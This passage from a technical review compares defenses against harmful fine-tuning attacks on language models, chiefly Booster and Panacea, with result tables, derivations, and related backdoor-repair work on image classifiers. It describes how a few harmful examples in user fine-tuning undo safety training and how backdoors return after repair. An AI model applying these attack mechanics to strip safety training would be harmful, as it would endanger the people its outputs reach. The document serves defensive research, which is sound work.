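The main experiments use Llama2-7B, with 5,000 safe and 5,000 harmful examples for safety training and 1,000 user examples from the film-review task. Huang and colleagues report these harmful scores:

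| Share p of harmful examples | SFT baseline | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| Average | 33.58 | 28.20 | 10.94 |

Average fine-tuning accuracy was 93.0 for Booster, 92.9 for Vaccine and 90.4 for the baseline.

Vaccine is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it uses no harmful data. RepNoise, a defense by Rosati and colleagues, uses harmful data to push the hidden embeddings of harmful examples toward random noise. But it averaged 31.02, so harmful data alone don't account for Booster's lead. A more serious concern is that Booster's harmful examples come from the same distribution as the attack's, while a real user's harmful data could look quite different.

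The protection also weakens as users supply more examples. With the harmful share fixed at 10%, Booster's harmful score rose from 3.8 with 500 examples to 50.9 with 2,500, while the baseline's rose from 13.6 to 75.3. One would expect this from a method that makes each harmful step less effective, since an attacker can take more steps.

Booster's effect varied by task and model. It lowered the harmful score from the baseline's 30.7 to 7.1 on news classification, but only from 40.7 to 36.7 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions and the task closest to everyday chatbot use. With Qwen2-7B on film reviews, it lowered the score from 25.5 to 1.6. Wang and colleagues later got weaker results from Booster in their tests of Panacea.

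The step length α needs care:

| α | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS | 31.8 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 72.4 | 78.0 | 75.3 |

At α = 0 Booster is ordinary safety training, so a step of 0.5 or more is much worse than no defense. Huang and colleagues suggest that large steps make training unstable and no longer resemble a real harmful step. In the bowl, for example, a step of length 5 from (3, 0.4) overshoots the bottom and lands at (0, −3.6), where h is 64.8. The simulated attack then raises the harmful loss, so the bracket no longer measures how much an attacker could gain.

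The weight λ also works best in a middle range. Setting it to zero removes the defense, and at very high values the harmful score rises again, probably because the penalty interferes with learning to refuse. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best values of both numbers differ between tasks. A provider has to choose them before knowing what users will train on.

Booster needs few harmful examples, but there seems to be a threshold between 20 and 50. The harmful score was 65.9 with 5 examples, 54.0 with 20, 5.1 with 50 and 2.3 with 100. With 20 or fewer, the model was again less safe than the undefended baseline. Beyond 50, more examples made no consistent difference. The score with all 5,000 was 4.0 in this test and 8.3 in the main experiment, so gaps of a few points probably mean little.

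Adding Vaccine's perturbation to the alignment loss improved Booster slightly but required a fourth pass. In a test with only 500 safe examples for alignment, the average harmful score was 62.12 for Vaccine, 45.08 for Booster and 41.20 for the combination. The combination's fine-tuning accuracy was 0.74 points lower than Booster's.

### Booster's stated origins

Huang and colleagues credit the simplified gradient to meta-learning, citing a 2017 paper by Finn, Abbeel and Levine and a 2019 follow-up by Rajeswaran and others. Meta-learning trains a model to improve quickly with a few further steps on a new task, so its objective, like Booster's, evaluates the loss after a simulated step. Booster has the opposite aim of making further training on harmful data ineffective.

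Booster's name refers to Vaccine, but the Booster paper describes the design as "completely different from Vaccine", because Vaccine counters embedding drift on safe answers, while Booster uses harmful data to simulate the attack.

A later version of the paper adds a note naming three papers with a similar regularizer. Li Shen co-wrote two of them. The third, by Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, is the closest to Booster mathematically. It minimizes

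L(w) + λ‖∇L(w)‖

to make image classifiers more accurate on new pictures. The gradient of the penalty is λHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives and v is the gradient rescaled to length 1. To avoid computing H, Zhao and colleagues take a step of length r uphill and use

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + rv) − ∇L(w)] / r.

Booster's gradient difference, ∇h(w) − ∇h(w − αv), approximates αHv using a downhill step, with H and v now computed from h. When the step is short, its opposite direction therefore matters little. The larger difference between the methods is that Zhao and colleagues penalize the steepness of the same loss they minimize, whereas Booster minimizes one loss and penalizes the steepness of another.

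Zhao and colleagues also show that SAM is the special case of their algorithm in which λ = r. Choosing λ and r separately gave somewhat better results. A wide network's error on CIFAR-100 was 18.99% with ordinary training, 16.53% with SAM and 16.02% with their method.

The first of Shen's two papers concerns an attack. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, wanted adversarial images made on one classifier to fool others. They solve

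min over x of [ max over ‖n‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + n) ],

where x is the adversarial image, which must stay close to the original, and L is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. The inner step changes each pixel by at most ε to make the attack fail, and the outer step adjusts the image until it works anyway. This is a true min-max problem with the same structure as SAM's, but over pixels instead of weights. Its inner step works against the attacker, and Booster's simulated step works for the attacker. Against Google's image-recognition service, the method raised the number of successes from 232 to 342 out of 500 images. Qin and colleagues cite no SAM paper either.

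Shen's other paper, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024), is closer to Booster in purpose. Min, Qin and colleagues took image classifiers from which a defender had removed a backdoor and retrained them on about 1,000 images, one to ten of which contained the attacker's trigger. The SAM-based defense that Shen had co-written in 2023 sought a flat loss on clean data, but its repair did not last, and the attack's average success rate rose from 3% back up to 87%.

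Their remedy moves the weights W partway back toward the backdoored weights W₀ and trains the model to behave correctly there:

min over W of L( W + ρ (W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖ )

The loss L is computed on correctly labeled images, some clean and some with a reconstructed trigger. With this method, the attack succeeded only 4.6% of the time after retraining. As in Booster, the shift simulates a relapse. But Booster shifts the weights along a gradient and minimizes the resulting change in loss, while Min and colleagues shift them along the difference between two sets of weights and minimize the loss at the shifted point.

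| | What shifts | Direction of the shift | What training minimizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Weights | Down the harmful loss | Alignment loss plus the drop in harmful loss |
| Zhao and colleagues | Weights | Up the training loss | Training loss plus its steepness |
| Qin and colleagues | Adversarial image | Up the attacker's loss | Attacker's loss at the shifted image |
| Min and colleagues | Weights | Toward the backdoored weights | Loss on correct labels at the shifted weights |

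The note is weak evidence that any of these papers inspired Booster. An early version of Booster cites none of them, and the first version could not have cited Min and colleagues' preprint, which appeared about a month later. The two citations also don't point to Shen in particular, since Zeyu Qin was a lead author of both papers.

Booster cites no SAM papers, even in its later version, so its only documented link to SAM is through Zhao and colleagues. The Vaccine paper had cited several SAM papers earlier the same year, so unfamiliarity with SAM can't explain the omission.

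## Panacea: adding a perturbation after fine-tuning

Vaccine and Booster prepare a model before an attack. Panacea leaves the safety training unchanged and adds a perturbation to the weights after the model has been fine-tuned on the user's data. Wang and colleagues arrived at this design through two experiments.

### Longer fine-tuning and random noise

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an SFT baseline, a Vaccine model and a RepNoise model on user data with 10% harmful examples. The models started with different harmful losses, but in all three the loss fell and the harmful score rose during training. The two defenses slowed these changes but didn't stop them. Wang and colleagues conclude that acting before fine-tuning is probably not the best way to counter the attack. Results from two defenses are weak evidence for this, although the rise in Booster's harmful score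 with more user examples also supports it.

In the second, they added Gaussian noise at four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, to the weights of a fine-tuned model. The noise raised the harmful loss and lowered the harmful score, and stronger noise lowered the score further. But accuracy on the user's task fell to 0.7% at the strongest setting.

Wang and colleagues interpret the lower harmful score as a return to safety. Some of the drop may instead reflect damage to the model, since a model that can no longer do the user's task may also be unable to write a coherent harmful answer for the moderation model to flag. Either way, random noise is no use to a provider, so the researchers looked for a perturbation that raises the harmful loss as much as possible for its size.

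### The objective and the algorithm

Panacea runs during the user's fine-tuning and tries to solve

max over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of λ(h(w + ε) − h(w)) − g(w) ]

Here g is the loss on the user's data (harmful examples included), h is the harmful loss on examples that the provider holds, and λ sets the balance between them. The objective favors weights that fit the user's data and whose harmful loss rises a lot under a small perturbation. Because h(w) has a minus sign, the objective even favors a model that is good at harmful answers before the perturbation, as long as the perturbation can undo this.

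Of these terms, only h(w + ε) depends on ε. A first-order expansion therefore gives

ε = ρ ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖.

Each step of fine-tuning then has four parts:

1. Compute ∇g(w) on a batch of the user's data.
2. Compute ∇h(w) on a batch of the provider's harmful examples and rescale it to length ρ to get ε.
3. Compute ∇h(w + ε) on the same harmful batch.
4. Return to w and move along λ(∇h(w + ε) − ∇h(w)) − ∇g(w).

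After the last step, the algorithm adds the most recent ε to the weights, and the provider deploys the model at w + ε.

Panacea computes the perturbation ε from scratch at every training step, and earlier values matter only through their effect on w. The provider therefore adds just one rescaled gradient, from one batch of harmful examples, after fine-tuning, although Wang and colleagues describe ε as optimized over the course of training.

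The experiments use LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices instead of the model's original weights, so the perturbation covers 25 million weights, or 0.37% of the model. The perturbation's default length is 1. If the noise strengths in the earlier experiment are standard deviations, even the weakest noise would have a length of about 5 over that many weights. Random noise has to be long because very little of it points in the direction that increases the harmful loss.

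### Opposite signs in Panacea and Booster

SAM uses the same formula for ε, with the training loss in place of h, and also computes a second gradient at the shifted point. SAM then discards the shift, whereas Panacea keeps the final shift. In the earlier two-weight example, with w = (3, 0.4) and ρ = 0.5, both methods shift the weights to (3.3, 0.8). SAM returns to (3, 0.4) before applying its update. If Panacea's training ended there, the provider would deploy the model at (3.3, 0.8), where the harmful loss is 8.645 instead of 5.3.

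Panacea also differs from SAM in that its inner and outer steps both raise the same quantity. SAM's problem is min-max because its inner step works against the outer step.

The contrast with Booster is sharper. For small ρ,

h(w + ε) − h(w) ≈ ρ‖∇h(w)‖,

so Panacea rewards a steep harmful loss, while Booster penalizes one. In the example, the gradient of Panacea's term is (3.3, 8) − (3, 4) = (0.3, 4), exactly the gradient of Booster's term. Booster descends it and Panacea ascends it. Wang and colleagues don't make this comparison, which follows from the two formulas.

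| | Loss behind the shift | Direction of the shift | Effect on that loss's steepness | Fate of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Training loss | Up | Lowers it | Discarded |
| Booster | Harmful loss | Down | Lowers it | Discarded |
| Panacea | Harmful loss | Up | Raises it | Last one kept |

The signs differ because Booster acts before harmful training, when a steep harmful loss would help the attacker, while Panacea acts afterward, when steepness makes a small perturbation more effective. That steepness could become a weakness if the user later fine-tuned the repaired model again, a case that Wang and colleagues did not test.

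### Panacea's stated origins

Wang and colleagues named Panacea after Vaccine but call the two defenses "fundamentally different", because Vaccine strengthens a model before the attack and Panacea restores it afterward. While preparing the final version of the paper, they came across Security Vectors, an older method that they acknowledge is similar.

In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) attach a small set of extra weights to the model and train these on 100 harmful examples until the model answers harmfully. During the user's fine-tuning, the extra weights stay switched on but frozen. The model already gives the answers in the harmful examples, so they produce almost no gradient and barely change it, but it still learns from ordinary examples. The provider switches the extra weights off after fine-tuning. In their tests, this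 kept Llama2-7B-Chat from learning harmful behavior from 1,000 harmful examples.

Wang and colleagues write that Security Vectors, unlike Panacea, fix the perturbation before fine-tuning rather than during it, and do not ensure that removing the extra weights raises the harmful loss as far as possible. A more important difference seems to be that Security Vectors keep the model's own weights from learning the harmful answers, whereas Panacea's weights do learn them. Without the final perturbation, Panacea's model had a harmful score of 44.3 on a school mathematics task, almost the same as the SFT baseline's 45.8.

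The Panacea paper's 154 references include neither the original SAM paper nor the AWP paper. One cited title mentions SAM, a 2025 paper by Fan and colleagues on making language models permanently forget dangerous knowledge, but Wang and colleagues cite it only in a list of 21 alignment-stage defenses. In their appendix, they derive the formula for ε from a Taylor expansion and Hölder's inequality without crediting any earlier use of it. Shen and Huang had published the same uphill step in FedSpeed two years earlier, so they very likely recognized it.

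### An earlier repair with SAM

Shen had also worked on repairing a compromised model before Panacea. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) starts with a backdoored image classifier and a small set of clean images, 5% of the training data. Shen is the third of five authors and not the corresponding author.

The obvious repair is to fine-tune the classifier on the clean images. This often fails, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that it does so because the classifier already handles those images well. The gradients are tiny, so the weights barely move and the backdoor survives. They also observed that the neurons behind the backdoor tend to have large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, fine-tunes with a version of SAM that perturbs large weights more:

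ε = ρ T²∇L(w) / ‖T∇L(w)‖,

where L is the loss on clean images and T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 95.71% of the time before any repair, 38.81% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.47% after FT-SAM. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 91.24% to 92.10%. Min and colleagues later undid the FT-SAM repair by retraining on a few poisoned images.

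FT-SAM and Panacea both repair a model after an attack by using perturbations along a gradient. FT-SAM computes its perturbation on clean data to get training unstuck and discards it after each step, while Panacea computes its perturbation on harmful data and keeps it in the model as the repair. Wang and colleagues' Panacea paper does not cite Zhu and colleagues' FT-SAM paper.

### Panacea's results

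The main experiments use Llama2-7B and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with 1,000 user examples and 1,000 harmful examples for the defense. Besides the earlier defenses, Wang and colleagues tested Antidote, which Huang had developed with others. After fine-tuning, Antidote removes weights it identifies as harmful. All rows except the last give harmful scores.

| Share p of harmful examples | SFT baseline | Vaccine | RepNoise | Booster | Antidote | Panacea |
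|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 27.5 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 45.8 | 25.4 | 32.0 | 42.3 | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| 15% | 56.2 | 40.3 | 42.9 | 60.7 | 32.7 | 29.1 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 69.3 | 35.3 | 34.8 |
| Average HS | 40.3 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 39.6 | 22.3 | 19.1 |
| Average FA | 15.8 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 16.2 |

Panacea more than halves the baseline's average harmful score without reducing accuracy. Its lead over Antidote is much smaller, at half a point when 20% of the data is harmful. When half the user's data is harmful, Panacea's harmful score is 65.5, which is lower than Vaccine's 76.0 but still far from safe.

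Nearly all the benefit comes from the perturbation added after fine-tuning, and preparing the weights for it during training seems to matter far less. With 10% harmful data, adding the perturbation lowered the harmful score from 44.3 to 20.1. Cutting λ to a tenth of its default value, which nearly removes the defense's influence on training, raised the score only to 22.5.

Wang and colleagues also tried maximizing λh(w) − g(w) with no perturbation. The best usable run had a harmful score of 39.1, and larger values of λ made the model produce nonsense. They attribute this to a conflict between the two goals, since the same weights have to fit the user's data and get worse at harmful answers. Panacea instead uses the perturbation to make the model worse at harmful answers, and the perturbation's fixed length limits how far it can move the weights.

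Rescaling the finished perturbation before adding it gave these results:

| Length relative to the default | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS | 32.9 | 20.1 | 12.9 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| FA | 17.8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 6.3 |

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their perturbation is close to optimal, but one 1.5 times as long was safer and no less accurate. A provider can easily adjust the length after training, which is a practical advantage over Booster, whose settings have to be chosen before the provider sees any user data.

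The benefit depends on the task. Adding the perturbation lowered the harmful score from 56.1 to 32.2 on film reviews, but only from 54.8 to 44.5 on news classification and from 23.0 to 18.7 on general instructions.

Panacea held up fairly well when the attack's harmful data came from a different source than the defense's. In that setting, its score on AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests, was 11.73 with 5% harmful data and 41.73 with 10%, compared with 74.62 and 84.81 for the baseline. In the ordinary setup with 5% harmful data, Vaccine did worse than the undefended model on AdvBench, scoring 25.19 against 7.50, although it did better on BeaverTails prompts.

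Wang and colleagues also measured which layers the perturbation changes most. In Llama2-7B these were the earlier layers, which they say agrees with T-Vaccine's finding that perturbing the last layers is counterproductive. In Gemma2-9B they were the middle and final layers, and in Qwen2-7B the final layers. Choosing layers that suit Llama2 may therefore not suit other models.

Since Panacea needs no special safety training, a provider can apply it to a model that someone else has aligned. It lowered the harmful score from 47.2 to 35.7 on Llama2-7B-Chat and from 54.4 to 15.6 on Gemma2-9B-It. However, it lengthened each customer's fine-tuning from 0.17 to 0.42 hours, while Booster added 1.29 hours once, during safety training. Panacea therefore adds more total computing time than Booster once a provider has six or more customers.

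### Booster's two scores on GSM8K

The Booster paper, by Huang and colleagues, reports a harmful score of 6.4 for Booster on GSM8K. The Panacea paper, by Wang and colleagues, reports 42.3 for the same method, task, model and share of harmful data. Huang co-wrote both papers.

A labeling problem may explain part of the gap. The Booster paper's main comparison gives the SFT baseline a score of 14.8 on GSM8K, supposedly with 10% harmful data. Its appendix lists 14.8 as the baseline's score at 5%, and at 10% it lists 23.2 for the baseline and 9.5 for Booster. The appendix figures are better for comparison.

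| | Booster paper | Panacea paper |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate in user fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Harmful examples for the defense | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Booster's λ and α | 5 and 0.1 | 100 and 0.01 |
| SFT baseline's HS at 10% | 23.2 | 45.8 |
| Booster's HS at 10% | 9.5 | 42.3 |

The smaller harmful dataset explains little, because Booster needed only about 50 harmful examples in Huang and colleagues' own test. Poor tuning is also an unlikely explanation, because Wang and colleagues searched a grid of settings that included the original ones, which presumably did no better than the ones they chose.

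The learning rate is the most likely cause. Doubling it makes every fine-tuning step twice as large, and the baseline's harmful score is about twice as high in the Panacea paper. Booster only reduces the effect of each step, so larger steps should make it less effective. The Booster paper includes a test with twice as many user examples at the lower rate, which doubles the number of steps instead of their size. This raised Booster's harmful score on GSM8K to 38.5, close to Wang and colleagues' figure, but the baseline's rose to 58.6, so Booster's was still 20 points lower. In the Panacea paper, the difference is 3.5 points. The learning rate can therefore explain Booster's high score, but not the loss of nearly all its advantage.

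Other defenses are also sensitive to the learning rate. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that two defenses that mix safety data into fine-tuning worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, though they did not test Booster. Their undefended model scored 56.0 on GSM8K at a rate of 0.00005, but with different harmful data.

### Tests by other groups

Vaccine and Booster have become common baselines for new defenses, for example in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026). The scores other groups report often show weaker protection than those in the original papers.

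*Safety Anchor* (2026) has one of the harshest results. The model is Qwen2.5-7B, and the figures are harmful scores:

| Share p of harmful examples | SFT baseline | Vaccine | Booster | Safety Anchor's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5 | 54.8 | 51.4 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 68.7 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 70.1 | 61.9 | 67.7 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 70.5 | 69.2 | 65.4 | 6.2 |
| Average | 68.95 | 62.80 | 61.08 | 6.10 |

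The attack is far stronger than in the Booster paper, where 5% harmful data gave the baseline a score of 21.9 on film reviews. Vaccine and Booster still help at 5%, but most of the benefit is gone by 30%. Lisa, a defense that alternates between safety data and user data during fine-tuning, averaged 34.78 in the same test, which fits Wang and colleagues' argument for acting later. Panacea did best, though the test comes from the paper that proposes it, as is usual for a new defense.

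*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compares Vaccine, Booster and their combination. All three models refused every harmful prompt before the attack. Afterward, Booster's model refused 50% of them, Vaccine's 30% and the combined model 20%. But the combined model's answers were the safest by OpenAI's moderation score, at 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine (lower is better). A model can evidently stop refusing without writing anything very harmful, so which defense does best depends on the measure. Some caution is warranted because the refusal rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests a small set of prompts, and because Booster's model improved on another measure of harm after the attack, from 27 to 19.

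*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, warns that a bad choice of Vaccine's perturbation radius or Booster's step length can make the defense fail or destabilize training. Booster's own results with long steps support this.

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OASIS* that the perturbations in existing alignment-stage defenses often conflict in direction with the harmful gradient, so the training inadvertently helps the model acquire harmful features. This criticism seems to apply to Vaccine and T-Vaccine, which choose their perturbations using only the loss on safe answers. OASIS makes each perturbation orthogonal to the harmful gradient and, like T-Vaccine, concentrates on selected layers. Tang and colleagues report harmful scores about 60% lower than with competing defenses, across four models and three tasks.
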